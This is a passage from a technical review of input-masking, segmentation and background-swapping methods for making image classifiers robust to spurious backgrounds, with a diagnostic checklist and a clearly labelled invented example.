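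These results are compatible with the advantage of early masking in the bird experiments. VGG-F had not been trained on masked images, so the false edges of an input mask hurt it more. Wallenberg and Forssén also tuned μ on masks that were too small and too large, but input masking had no setting to tune. Their distractors were competing objects, and a weak leak seldom lets such an object determine the predicted class. If the background is spuriously correlated with the class in training, however, a predictor trained with the same leak can learn to amplify the leaked signal.

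A mask that was too large did little harm when the image contained only one object, but gradually more when it contained others. A mask that was too small did harm in both cases.

Wang and Lu reach the opposite recommendation, which is to cover too much rather than too little. They damaged the masks that tell their method which part of a Waterbirds image is background. An eroded mask therefore leaves some background untouched, and a dilated one covers part of the bird. With severe errors, which added or removed 40% of the mask's area or shifted it by 10% of the image's width or height, worst-group accuracy was as follows:

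| Background mask | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 85.4% |
| Dilated, covers part of the bird | 80.9% |
| Shifted | 78.9% |
| Eroded, leaves background at the edge | 76.4% |
| With holes, leaves background in several places | 70.7% |

Mild errors, with a 10% change in area or a 2% shift, cost between 0.6 and 4 points.

Two things cast doubt on these numbers. The same method scored 93.1% and 94.5% on Waterbirds elsewhere in the study, and 85.4% is much closer to its average over Waterbirds and UrbanCars. Also, if the background fills more than 71% of a picture, dilating its mask by 40% covers the whole picture, including the bird. An accuracy of 80.9% is then hard to explain, unless the method often left the image unchanged, which it can do when it finds no good layer for a correction.

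The recommendation might still be right for this method, because it rebuilds the features it covers from their surroundings. A hard early mask does not do this, so any part of the bird it covers is lost. Someone who uses such a mask can find out whether making it too small or too large lowers accuracy more by shrinking and enlarging the true outlines of some validation images, preferably with changed backgrounds, and running the trained predictor on each version.

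## Segmentation masks and background swapping as alternatives

A selector trained on class labels has to learn what an object is while it learns the task, and the classification loss rewards it for keeping background that helps predict the label, such as the water around a bird. Two alternatives avoid this problem. One takes its masks from a general segmentation model, which has already learned object boundaries from other images. The other uses masks only to create training images with swapped backgrounds, then trains an ordinary classifier that takes whole images as input. Anyone who proposes a learned mask should test it against both.

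### OCCAM

OCCAM, the method in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, needs no training on the task. It works as follows:

1. A segmentation model called HQES outlines every object and region without naming them. OCCAM discards masks that cover less than 0.1% of the image or consist of more than 30 pieces. It also discards any mask that covers at least six of eight points on the image's border (the corners and the middles of the sides), since such a mask is probably background.
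2. For each remaining mask, OCCAM paints everything else grey, cuts out a square around the object and resizes it to the full image size.
3. A classifier such as CLIP processes each cut-out separately and gives a probability for each class.
4. A foreground score ranks the cut-outs.
5. The class probabilities of the top-ranked cut-out give the answer.

OCCAM scores cut-outs without labels using entropy, −Σ pₖ·log pₖ, which is low when one class gets most of the probability. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09. OCCAM averages the entropy over five CLIP models and picks the cut-out with the lowest average. To measure how good the masks are, the researchers also used the probability of the correct class as a score, which requires the true label and so produces an oracle mask.

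On the background subset of ImageNet-D, OCCAM reached 78.5% accuracy with HQES masks and 71.5% with masks from FT-Dinosaur, a slot-based method that divides an image's features among a fixed number of vectors (here five) and aims for one object per vector. Both results evidently relied on the true label, because the CLIP scores reported alongside them match those obtained with it. The 7-point difference suggests that HQES outlines objects more accurately, but accuracy without labels would probably be lower than 78.5%.

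The next table compares the two ways of choosing a mask, using one CLIP model and HQES masks. In the last row, lower values are better.

| Test | Whole image | Lowest entropy | True label (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, background subset | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
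| CounterAnimal, common minus counter | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points |

Without labels, OCCAM keeps most of the oracle's gain on ImageNet-D but only about a quarter of it on Waterbirds, and on Mixed-Rand it does worse than using no mask. Some of the gains may come from enlarging the object rather than removing the background.

This kind of oracle can also make a method look better than it is. In a two-class task, if five useless masks each led to a random answer, at least one answer would be right 97% of the time, and the oracle would pick it. This seems to have had little effect on Waterbirds. The true bird outlines gave 96.7% there, and the oracle chose something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled images. The researchers report no such check for the perfect score on UrbanCars.

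### Why choosing the object is hard

On Waterbirds, replacing the true outlines with HQES masks chosen by the oracle lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.7 points. Choosing among the same masks by entropy instead lowered it by another 9.2 points. Picking the cut-out with the highest class probability gave 78.6%, compared with 83.6% for whole images.

The researchers also tested the scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs by measuring how well each one separated the main object's mask from the others. The true-label score and entropy were almost equally good by this measure, with AUCs of 0.901 and 0.896. However, AUC compares masks two at a time, while OCCAM requires the right mask to outrank every other mask in the picture. If the bird's mask outranks a random other mask 90% of the time and the picture contains ten others, the chance that it outranks all ten could be as low as 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

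Low entropy also means only that the classifier is confident about a region. A second animal can be just as recognisable as the target, and the classifier might confidently label a patch of sea "waterbird". As with Hu and Jacobs's digits, confidence alone can't determine which of two clear objects the user meant.

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, add a second signal, an objectness score w from their detector that estimates how likely each box is to contain an object of any kind. They choose the box with the highest w·p, where p is the classifier's confidence in its top class for that box. They then compare this value with w₁·p_F, where p_F is the confidence for the whole image and w₁ is the highest objectness score of any box, and take the answer with the larger value.

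For example, if the chosen box has w = 0.6 and p = 0.7, its value is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If 0.6 is also the highest objectness score and the classifier is 60% confident about the whole image, the whole-image answer gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the rule picks the box. If the background raises that confidence to 90%, the whole-image answer gets 0.54 and the rule picks it instead. The rule may therefore still fail when a misleading background makes the classifier confidently wrong. Janouskova and colleagues found that classifying only the box lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, and that combining it with the whole image restored accuracy while keeping the gains on unusual photographs.

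### Using masks only in training

Segmentation masks can also guide a network's training without being needed afterwards. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) does this by adding a loss on a vision transformer's attention. If an object covers k patches, the target attention weight from each of those patches is 1/k to every patch of the object and zero to the rest of the image. The loss is the distance between the actual and target weights at a few selected layers, multiplied by 0.7 and added to the classification loss.

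The paper describes computing the desired weights by applying softmax to a row of zeros and ones, but this would not give 1/k for each of the k object patches and zero for the others. With 20 object patches out of 196, it would leave 76% of the weight on the rest of the image. Dividing each row by its sum gives the intended result. Anyone who implements this should check how the code computes these weights.

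Trivedy and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a set of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and used an image generator to replace the backgrounds with oceans, deserts, forests, meadows and beaches. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't. When one transformer was trained without the attention loss, its score fell from 82.9% on the original images to 73.6% on the new backgrounds. When it was trained with the loss, its score fell from 83.9% to 81.7%. Two other transformers lost about 7 points without the attention loss and 2 to 3 with it.

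The loss only constrains patches on objects, so background content can still reach the classifier. The method also needs object outlines for the training images. COCO includes them, and Trivedy and colleagues suggest using a general segmentation model for datasets without outlines, but did not test this.

#### A gate for unreliable masks

Automatic outlines are sometimes wrong, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FVG-PT*, train a small network to estimate how reliable each one is. They start with CLIP models adapted by prompt tuning, which learns a few extra input vectors and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. They add small adapter layers and train them so that the model's prediction for the whole image resembles its prediction for the masked foreground.

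The foreground reliability gate receives three numbers: how much the mask lowers the entropy of the prediction, how similar the predictions with and without the mask are, and how much of the image the mask covers. It outputs a trust score r between 0 and 1, which sets the balance in the training loss

r·KL(p_fg ‖ p) + (1 − r)·KL(p_full ‖ p)

Here p is the adapted model's prediction, p_fg and p_full are the earlier model's predictions for the foreground and the whole image, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The gate learns to output 1 when the masked image has a lower classification loss than the whole image, and 0 otherwise.

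Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy on the classes used in training was 81.56% when the adapters learned from class labels alone. Adding foreground guidance without the gate, which meant trusting every mask, lowered accuracy slightly to 81.04%. Adding the guidance with the gate raised accuracy to 82.40%.

Accuracy on classes not used in training fell from 70.03% to 63.45% with the gated guidance. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to useful knowledge in the backgrounds, but the adapters may instead have overfitted to the training classes. For new classes, the complete method leaves out the adapters and mixes in the original CLIP's predictions, which gives 73.62% accuracy with or without foreground guidance.

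The gate may also fail when backgrounds correlate with labels, which is where robustness matters most. If most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, removing the water can raise the classification loss even when the mask is perfect, so the gate would learn to rely less on accurate masks. None of the 11 datasets tests performance on images with changed backgrounds.

### Automated Background Swapping

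Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, argue against removing the background at test time, because this requires a reliable mask for every new image and adds computation. Their method, AutoBackSwap, changes the training images instead:

1. A person labels a few hundred training images by marking which cells of a 16×16 grid contain the object. For Waterbirds, this took one person a little over four hours for 287 of the 4,795 training images.
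2. A small network learns from these labels to estimate, for each cell, the probability that it belongs to the foreground. It then processes the whole training set.
3. Two thresholds turn the probabilities into two masks. The mask for cutting out the object leaves out doubtful cells, so that little of the old background comes along. The mask for clearing the background removes doubtful cells too, so that no piece of the object stays behind.
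4. An inpainting network fills the hole in each background.
5. For each training example, the program draws a cut-out object, then a class at random, then a background from an image of that class. It rotates, resizes and shifts the object, pastes it onto the background, and trains the classifier with the object's label.

Ideally, the program would draw the type of background at random, but this requires background labels. Drawing a class at random instead works almost as well because class and background are correlated in the original training set. In the new images, every label is equally likely to appear with any background, so the background no longer helps predict the label. The background is then clutter that a classifier can learn to ignore.

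#### When no training image breaks the correlation

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

| Method | 95% version | 100% version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and DFR fail when the training set has no birds on the wrong background, while AutoBackSwap creates such images itself and loses less than a point. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method also alters foregrounds and backgrounds. It uses the true outline of every training bird, yet AutoBackSwap beats it by 13.1 points with coarse labels for 6% of the images. With a vision transformer, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8% in the 100% version and Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's method scored 45.5%, but Roder and Schweighofer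 did not retune the methods for the transformer.

Group DRO's 82.2% is well below the 91.4% reported elsewhere, probably in part because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. This is closer to what a user without background labels could do, but they also looked at worst-group validation accuracy, which requires those labels, when tuning each method's settings.

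This method also has an advantage on Waterbirds because the test images there are cut-and-paste composites too. Two other datasets in the study contain generated images, which have no pasted edges. On Spawrious, which shows four dog breeds in changing surroundings, AutoBackSwap's gains varied. In one of the six settings it raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5%, but in the easiest it scored 88.9%, about the same as ordinary training (89.1%). On Spurious Vehicles, a new dataset by Roder and Schweighofer, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%, or to 90.1% with full segmentation masks instead of the small network's masks. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on pasted test images, but the study didn't test the method on unedited photographs with unusual backgrounds.

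A large pretrained model may not need such training. On Spawrious, a large CLIP model that had not been trained on the task beat AutoBackSwap in the worst group in three of the six settings. On Waterbirds it scored 31.5%, compared with 83.6% for the CLIP model in the OCCAM study. The text descriptions probably explain much of the difference. OCCAM's researchers gave CLIP the names of the 200 species and then grouped its answers, while Roder and Schweighofer gave it only the two class names.

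#### Which steps need care

The quality of the fill affects accuracy less than the choice of grid labels does. Filling the holes with the average colour of the remaining background, for instance, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points compared with the inpainting network. Marking every grid cell that contained even one pixel of the bird lowered accuracy slightly, but marking only cells completely filled by the bird lowered it sharply. Labels that are too tight miss parts of the bird, which can then remain in the backgrounds and appear with the wrong label.

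AutoBackSwap can't remove a false cue that lies on the object, and it can produce implausible scenes. It also removes any benefit from backgrounds that would have remained informative in deployment. Training on Mixed-Rand images likewise lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet-9 photographs.

But background swapping doesn't have to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to all of ImageNet, using existing segmentation and inpainting models. Six trained classifiers help pick, for each image, a cut-out that still shows the class and a background that doesn't, and the new images can be mixed with originals during training. With basic data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as flips), a ViT-B transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 69.5% to 75.5%. With the strongest augmentation it stayed at 81.9%, so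 swapping partly replaces other augmentation. On tests with changed images, accuracy rose by roughly 2 to 19 points. Preparing the images took almost 30 hours on one multi-GPU machine, about twice as long as training a ViT-B, but users can reuse the images for every later network.

### MaskTune

An earlier method hides the parts of each image that a trained classifier relied on, so that it has to learn to use other features. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) train a classifier normally and compute an attribution map for each training image. They black out every location where the attribution is more than two standard deviations above that image's average, then train the classifier on the masked images for one more epoch at a low learning rate. Longer training on these images made the classifier lose useful features it had already learned.

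MaskTune needs no outlines or background labels. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 80.8% to 86.4%, but these figures aren't comparable with most others because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first corrected mislabelled species and removed images with a second bird. On ImageNet-9, it raised Mixed-Rand accuracy from 75.6% to 78.6% and reduced the background gap only from 14.2 to 12.5 points.

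MaskTune hides features wherever they are, so it can also help with false cues on the object. On portraits where hair colour correlates with gender, it raised worst-group accuracy in recognising hair colour from 47.2% to 78.0%. But if the classifier already relies on the bird, MaskTune hides the bird. It also can't hide a cue spread over the whole image, such as a slight colour shift from one camera.

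### Choosing between the three routes

| | Mask learned for the task | General segmentation mask | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Class labels are enough | None, but needs a rule for choosing the object | A few hundred coarse masks, or a segmentation model that knows the objects |
| Extra cost in use | Selector runs on every image | Segmentation, then one classifier run per object | None |
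| Effect of a bad mask | Can spoil that prediction | Can spoil that prediction | Spoils some training images |
| Useful context | Lost if the mask is strict | Lost, unless combined with the whole image | Still visible, but the classifier has learned to ignore it |
| What a user can inspect | The mask | The mask and the rejected objects | Only attribution maps |

None of these studies tests all three approaches with the same network and data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0% for iFAM, 93.0% for AutoBackSwap and 86.8% for OCCAM with entropy, but iFAM started from DINOv2, which reached about 95.8% without any mask. A fair comparison would use the same pretrained network for all three.

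Background swapping is the natural first choice when the builder can retrain the classifier and must process many images with little compute. It also has the best evidence for training sets in which the false cue always holds. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, AutoBackSwap reached 92.2% with a ResNet-50, while AIM's learned masks reached 78.1% with a ConvNeXt-tiny.

A general segmentation model suits cases where retraining is impossible or where the user can point to the object, which removes the hardest step. In other cases, it can require considerable computation. OCCAM, for example, runs an encoder 40 times per image when there are eight candidate objects and an ensemble of five models. General models may also fail on industrial or scientific images unlike their training data. A small detector trained with a few hours of labelling, or a mask learned from class labels, may work better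 on such images.

The case for a learned mask is strongest when nobody can outline the objects in advance or when users need to check each decision. A hard mask on the input shows exactly which pixels the predictor received, and with iFAM a user can switch off a part that covers furniture. If a classifier was trained on swapped backgrounds, users can only estimate what it relied on in a single image, but they can measure its overall reliance on backgrounds by pasting held-out objects onto new scenes and counting how often its answer changes.

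## Finding out why a mask fails

A classifier with a learned mask can give the wrong label because the selector picked the wrong region or because the predictor mislabeled the right one. It can also give the right label with a mask that has little to do with the object, which may go unnoticed until the backgrounds change. Neither accuracy alone nor a few good-looking example masks can distinguish these cases. Each needs a different repair, so it helps to know which one has occurred before changing the design.

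### A background that predicts the label

A selector trained only on the classification loss isn't penalized for keeping water that helps identify waterbirds. iFAM's results were weaker without its part-shaping losses, which suggests the same.

Penalising large masks doesn't necessarily help, and some penalties may favour the background. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) trained a selector to produce a hard mask that leaves as little information as possible in the masked image while still allowing a predictor to name the class. They estimated this information by how hard it was for another network to compress and reconstruct the masked image. One task was to count the digits in photographs of house numbers. When the penalty was strong, the masks hid the digits and left the area around them visible, because digits have many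 sharp edges and so add more to the penalty than a plain wall does. The same penalty could favour calm water over a feathered bird.

Hidayat's background-follow rate can expose this failure if the tester replaces the whole background, including any part inside the mask. Replacing only the pixels outside the mask would miss the problem, because the water is inside it.

For vision transformers, *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* describes a check that needs no new backgrounds, only a bounding box. It removes one patch token at a time from a correctly classified image and records how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. This drop is the token's influence. The method then computes two ratios:

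A-TSI = average influence outside the box ÷ average influence inside it

M-TSI = largest influence outside the box ÷ largest influence inside it

A value above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object by that measure. On ImageNet, models with the same architecture but different training relied on the surroundings to different degrees. The false cues included watermarks.

Tokens outside the box can have a large total influence even when A-TSI is low. Suppose 46 tokens inside the box have an average influence of 0.01 and 150 tokens outside have an average influence of 0.002. The ratio is only 0.2, but the influences outside add up to 0.30, compared with 0.46 inside. Removing one token at a time also underestimates the influence of repeated cues. If 80 patches show water and one is removed, the model can still use the other 79.

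### A mask that encodes the class

The selector usually processes the whole image, so it can classify the image itself and encode the class for the predictor in the mask's position, size or shape. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on MNIST with L2X, which trains a selector and a predictor together and fixes the number of pixels the selector may keep. With one pixel per image, L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given the whole image.

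One pixel of a handwritten digit can't contain enough evidence to identify the digit. But an MNIST image has 784 pixel positions and there are only ten classes, so the selector can assign a position to each class. For example, it can classify an image as a 3 and unmask the position assigned to 3. The predictor learns which position goes with which digit and can ignore the pixel's value.

A sparsity penalty encourages the mask to encode the class in its choice of pixels, because such a code needs only one pixel, while a mask that shows the classifier real evidence might need a hundred. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under such a penalty reveals at most one pixel.

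Their check, EVAL-X, replaces the predictor with an evaluator trained without the selector. The evaluator trains on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden at random. It learns to predict the class from the visible pixels but has no chance to learn the selector's code. The table compares each method's accuracy on MNIST with its own predictor and with the evaluator. INVASE and BASE-X also train the selector and predictor together, while REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks.

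| Method | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. It also did so on chest X-rays, dropping from 75.0% to 54.0% at telling enlarged hearts from normal ones, with about half of the images showing each. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by how well they supported a diagnosis, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08.

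A new classifier trained on the masked images cannot adequately replace EVAL-X, because it can learn the code just as the old one did and would then give the same misleading result.

#### Codes in larger masks

A mask that covers whole regions can also encode the class. Zhmoginov and colleagues made images that each contained one of five digits and four solid rectangles. Their selector often opened some of the rectangles and avoided the digit, yet the classifier was still about 99% accurate. When they opened another random rectangle in each mask, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

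Part of that drop came from the unfamiliar masks. Fine-tuning the classifier on randomised masks brought accuracy on the worst digit back up to 70.3%. With the masks randomised from the start of training, the selector concentrated on the digits, and accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit.

In the house-number task, the mask's size encoded the number of digits. Masks for one-digit numbers were almost entirely open, and masks for four-digit numbers were mostly closed. Predicting the number of digits from mask size alone was 59% accurate, only 3 percentage points below the classifier that received the masked photograph. Adding random openings during training mostly fixed this as well.

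Another remedy is to change what fills the closed locations. If every hidden pixel becomes 0, the predictor can easily detect the mask. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) replaces hidden values with random draws from the training data. If the filled input had exactly the same distribution as real data, the predictor couldn't distinguish original values from replacements, and a code would be impossible. But the method draws each feature independently, which makes a code harder to detect without ruling it out. The paper's experiments found no leakage, even with strongly correlated features. Photographs are harder because neighbouring pixels are so alike that independent draws look like static, and a convolutional predictor could probably still detect the mask's edge.

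If a selector never learns from the class labels, its training doesn't reward it for developing a code. Aniraj and colleagues tested FOUND, a general detector of conspicuous objects that is not trained on the class labels, as an early mask on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.2%, only slightly below the 97.0% of iFAM, whose selector is trained jointly with the classifier and does learn from the labels.

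#### What the hidden pixels contributed

Some codes are harder to detect because the selected region does contain evidence. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines a selection as encoding if knowing that the selector chose the region gives information about the label beyond what the region's contents provide.

One example uses three random bits, a, b and c. The label equals a with 90% probability if c is 1, and b with 90% probability if c is 0. The selector reveals only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0, so a predictor that copies the revealed bit is right 90% of the time. If someone always revealed a instead, copying it would be right only 70% of the time, since a is irrelevant in half of the cases. The other 20 points come from c, which the selector used but didn't show.

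EVAL-X doesn't reliably detect this. Its evaluator would also copy the revealed bit and be right 90% of the time, so the encoding selection would score better than a non-encoding one that always reveals *a*. Puli and colleagues found the same problem in an image test with four patches, where colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X, limited to one patch, selected the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts an estimate of the information in the choice itself, and it ranked the encoding selections below the non-encoding ones. It requires training additional models, whose errors can distort the score.

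Whether such a selection is a fault depends on its purpose. A selector that uses a cue to pick the right one of two animals works as intended, as in Hu and Jacobs's experiments with digits. Such a selection becomes a problem when the hidden cue is spurious or when a user assumes the mask shows everything that affected the answer.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) give an exact condition for avoiding any leakage, which is that the probability of a selection may depend only on the values that the selection reveals. They tested four methods on a problem with ten binary features, and all four, including REAL-X, predicted more accurately than the revealed features alone allow.

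Almost every selector in image classification violates this condition, because it processes the whole image before choosing. Even a perfect outline of a bird reveals that the selector found no better candidate elsewhere. The glimpse model RAM satisfies the condition because it starts at a random location and chooses each later glimpse using only the contents of earlier ones. Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a similar step-by-step method, but note that the selector must make its first choice without any information about the input. For most image classifiers, a more practical goal is to keep the amount of information in the mask small and measure it.

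### A distractor that resembles the target

A selector can find an object of the right kind but choose the wrong one. Zhmoginov and colleagues tested this with two or four MNIST digits in a 56×56 image. The label was the class of the smallest digit. In most images the mask hid everything except the area around that digit, though it occasionally let through parts of a larger one. In most runs, training and test accuracy reached 95% with two digits and 90% with four.

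In some runs, however, test accuracy was 10 to 20 points below training accuracy. Zhmoginov and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, because the selector and predictor together have more capacity to memorise the training images. This is plausible, since a selector that couldn't tell the target from the distractors should have trouble on the training images too. Oosterhuis and colleagues also suspect that leakage makes overfitting worse. A selector can memorise a training image's label and encode it in the mask, but this doesn't help with new images.

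The gap between training and test accuracy could also arise because the selector memorised which digit to choose in each training image and then chooses the wrong one in new images. To tell these explanations apart, a tester can count how often a wrong answer matches the class of a distractor. If an image contains two digits of different classes, a random wrong answer would match the distractor one time in nine. A much higher share suggests that the selector chose the wrong digit or let both through. If the share is near one in nine, the predictor more likely misclassified the right digit.

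These experiments also don't show whether the selector learned to recognise shapes. Size always identified the target, so the selector may have looked only for the smallest digit. A follow-up test could make all digits the same size and mark the target in some other way, such as with a frame. The selector would have to train on that mark too, because nothing else would identify the target.

### Right answers with the wrong attention

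A mask can be wrong even when the background contains no false cue and the classifier makes no mistakes. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studied this with mosaics of nine segments, only one of which determined the class. A selector gave each segment a softmax weight, and a classifier predicted the class from the weighted average of all nine. Because the researchers knew which segment mattered, they could count how often the selector gave it the highest weight.

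They constructed three simple cases in which the classifier reached 100% accuracy but the selector was right only about 70% of the time:

- The selector ranked one of three classes below the background. The averaged input then looked different for that class, and the predictor learned to recognise it anyway. With cars, planes and birds, this would be like answering "bird" whenever the selector finds neither a car nor a plane.
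- The selector was too simple to separate objects from background, but the predictor learned to compensate for its errors.
- The predictor was powerful enough to classify a nearly even average of all nine segments, so it succeeded before the selector had learned where to look. A mask that stays open over a whole photograph is the equivalent.

The problem also occurred in mosaics of CIFAR-10 photographs, where the relevant photograph showed a car, plane or bird. Accuracy was 95.04%, but the selector favoured the right photograph in only 79.77% of cases. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, raised that share to 91.43% and left accuracy about the same, at 95.8%. Penalising spread-out weights concentrated them somewhat but hardly improved the selection (79.97%), so concentrating the weights doesn't guarantee that they favour the right photograph.

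Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, explain why training stops correcting the selector. Let α be the share of attention on the object, C the number of classes and μ the strength of the predictor's response to the object, which grows during training. In a simplified linear version of the problem, the losses work out as

soft attention: log(1 + (C − 1)·e^(−αμ))

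hard attention: α·log(1 + (C − 1)·e^(−μ)) + (1 − α)·log C

Soft attention averages the segments and classifies the result. Hard attention classifies one segment at a time, so if that segment is background, the predictor can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of log C for C equally likely classes.

With three classes, μ = 10 and half of the attention on the object, the soft loss is only 0.013. Moving all the attention to the object could lower the loss by at most 0.013, so training does little to improve the selector. The hard loss is 0.55, and correct attention would remove nearly all of it. But hard attention learns slowly at the start, when it mostly classifies background segments.

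Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained with soft attention first and switched to hard attention later. They measured the share of mosaics in which both the weight on the right segment and the probability of the right class were high. With five CIFAR-10 photographs per mosaic, the switch raised this share from 37.1% to 59.0%, while accuracy hardly changed (75.3% and 76.6%). With twenty CIFAR-100 photographs, the share stayed about the same (67.0% and 66.8%), so switching doesn't reliably help.

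The check sorts test images into four groups, by whether the selector and the answer were each right. The share of images with a wrong selection and a right answer shows how often inspecting the mask would mislead a user. The check requires knowing the object's true location in at least a few hundred images, and it doesn't show whether the misplaced attention makes the classifier less robust. AIM, for example, became much more accurate on changed backgrounds without placing more of its attribution on the bird.

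### Inputs crafted to attract attention

An attacker can mislead a classifier by adding a patch designed to attract its attention. Softmax makes transformers vulnerable to this because all tokens share a fixed total weight. If 195 of 196 tokens have equal scores and the other scores 8 points higher, it receives about 94% of the weight. Researchers have built small patches that exploit this in vision transformers and change the answer even when they don't cover the object.

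A hard mask blocks such a patch only if the selector leaves it out. But the selector processes the whole image, so the patch may cause the selector to keep the patch or to drop the object. Aniraj and colleagues mention earlier work in which limiting the receptive field and masking targeted patches made networks more robust to attacks, but iFAM's benchmarks involve unusual backgrounds and false cues, not attacks.

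As a first check, a tester can paste ordinary conspicuous objects, such as bright stickers, into random background locations and count how often the mask or the answer changes. Frequent changes reveal a weakness, but passing this test is little evidence that the network can resist attacks, because a random sticker is much less effective than a patch optimised against that network.

### The diagnostic procedure

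The following checks are ordered from least to most effort. They require test images whose object outlines are known and whose backgrounds don't predict the class.

1. Change only the pixels outside the mask and count changed predictions. First keep the original mask fixed, so that any change must come from a leak through soft weights or receptive fields. With a hard mask on the input there should be no changes at all, and even one indicates a programming error. Then let the selector choose again, which shows how often the hidden pixels affect the answer through the choice of mask. Use pieces of real photographs as replacements, to limit missingness bias. Few changes don't prove that the mask is on the object, since it may have kept a spurious background.

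2. Substitute an oracle mask, here the true outline. Errors that disappear are probably selection errors, and those that remain are probably recognition errors. Two further masks help to locate the fault. Keeping only what lies inside both the learned mask and the outline removes leftover background, and keeping what lies inside either one restores missing parts of the object. If accuracy falls with the oracle mask, the predictor may have relied on a code or may just be unused to exact outlines. Fine-tuning it on outlined images for a short time can help to separate these explanations. An oracle result also can't show that any selector trained from class labels would find such masks.

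3. Classify from the mask alone. Train a small network on the masks as black-and-white pictures and test it on new ones. Do the same with the true outlines, because a heron's outline legitimately differs from a duck's. A clearly higher score for the learned masks suggests a code. It doesn't prove that the predictor uses the code, which randomising the masks can test. A score at the level of guessing doesn't rule out encoding either. In the example with three bits, the choice between a and b says nothing about the label until it is combined with the revealed value.

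4. Compare with a fixed central mask of the same average area and with a fully open mask, training a predictor for each. If the learned mask only equals the central one, its benefit may come from removing the margins. That could also mean that the test images are too well centred to show a difference, so repeat the comparison with off-centre objects. Beating the open mask doesn't show that the selector found the object, because a code or a central position could have the same effect.

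5. Repeat all of this over several training seeds. Agreement between runs doesn't make a mask correct, though, since every run can learn the same shortcut from the same data.

### An invented case

All numbers in this example are invented. A classifier for ten bird species uses a hard input mask learned from class labels. In the training images, each species appears mainly in its own habitat. The classifier is 97% accurate on ordinary test images. A second test uses 1,000 new photographs, 100 per species, in which each bird appears in the habitat of another species, chosen at random.

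| Check (invented data) | Result out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Learned mask | 720 correct |
| Outside pixels changed, mask kept | 0 answers changed |
| Outside pixels changed, selector run again | 118 answers changed |
| True outline | 905 correct |
| Only what lies in both the mask and the outline | 884 correct |
| Everything in either the mask or the outline | 741 correct |
| Network that receives only the learned mask | 240 correct |
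| Network that receives only the true outline | 230 correct |
| Fixed central mask | 715 correct |
| Fully open mask | 655 correct |

The classifier makes 280 errors. The first check finds no leak, so a stricter mask operation would not help. The 118 changed answers show that the selector's choice depends on the surroundings, but they do not show whether this dependence is harmful.

Using the true outlines corrects 215 of the 280 errors but makes 30 previously correct images wrong, raising the number correct from 720 to 905. About three quarters of the errors therefore seem to come from the selector. Removing leftover background from the learned masks fixes most of these (884 correct), while restoring missing parts of the birds fixes few (741 correct). The masks include too much background more often than they cut off parts of the bird.

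The wrong answers support the idea that the classifier is using the habitat. In 190 of the 280 errors, it named the species that normally lives in the new habitat. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine other species, about 31 would name that species. A second bird in the picture could also cause selection errors, but it would not explain why the wrong answers so often match the habitat.

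There is little sign of a code in the learned masks. On their own they give 24% accuracy, and the true outlines give 23%, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The masks could still carry a code that works only in combination with the visible pixels, but the predictor probably doesn't depend heavily on one, because it performs well with the true outlines.

The learned mask classifies 65 more images correctly than the fixed open mask, but only 5 more than the fixed central mask. Over five seeds, the learned mask gets 720, 655, 741, 698 and 730 images right, an average of 709 with a standard deviation of 34. The central mask averages 715 with a standard deviation of 5. The learned mask has therefore not been shown to outperform the central mask on these images, and its results vary much more between seeds.

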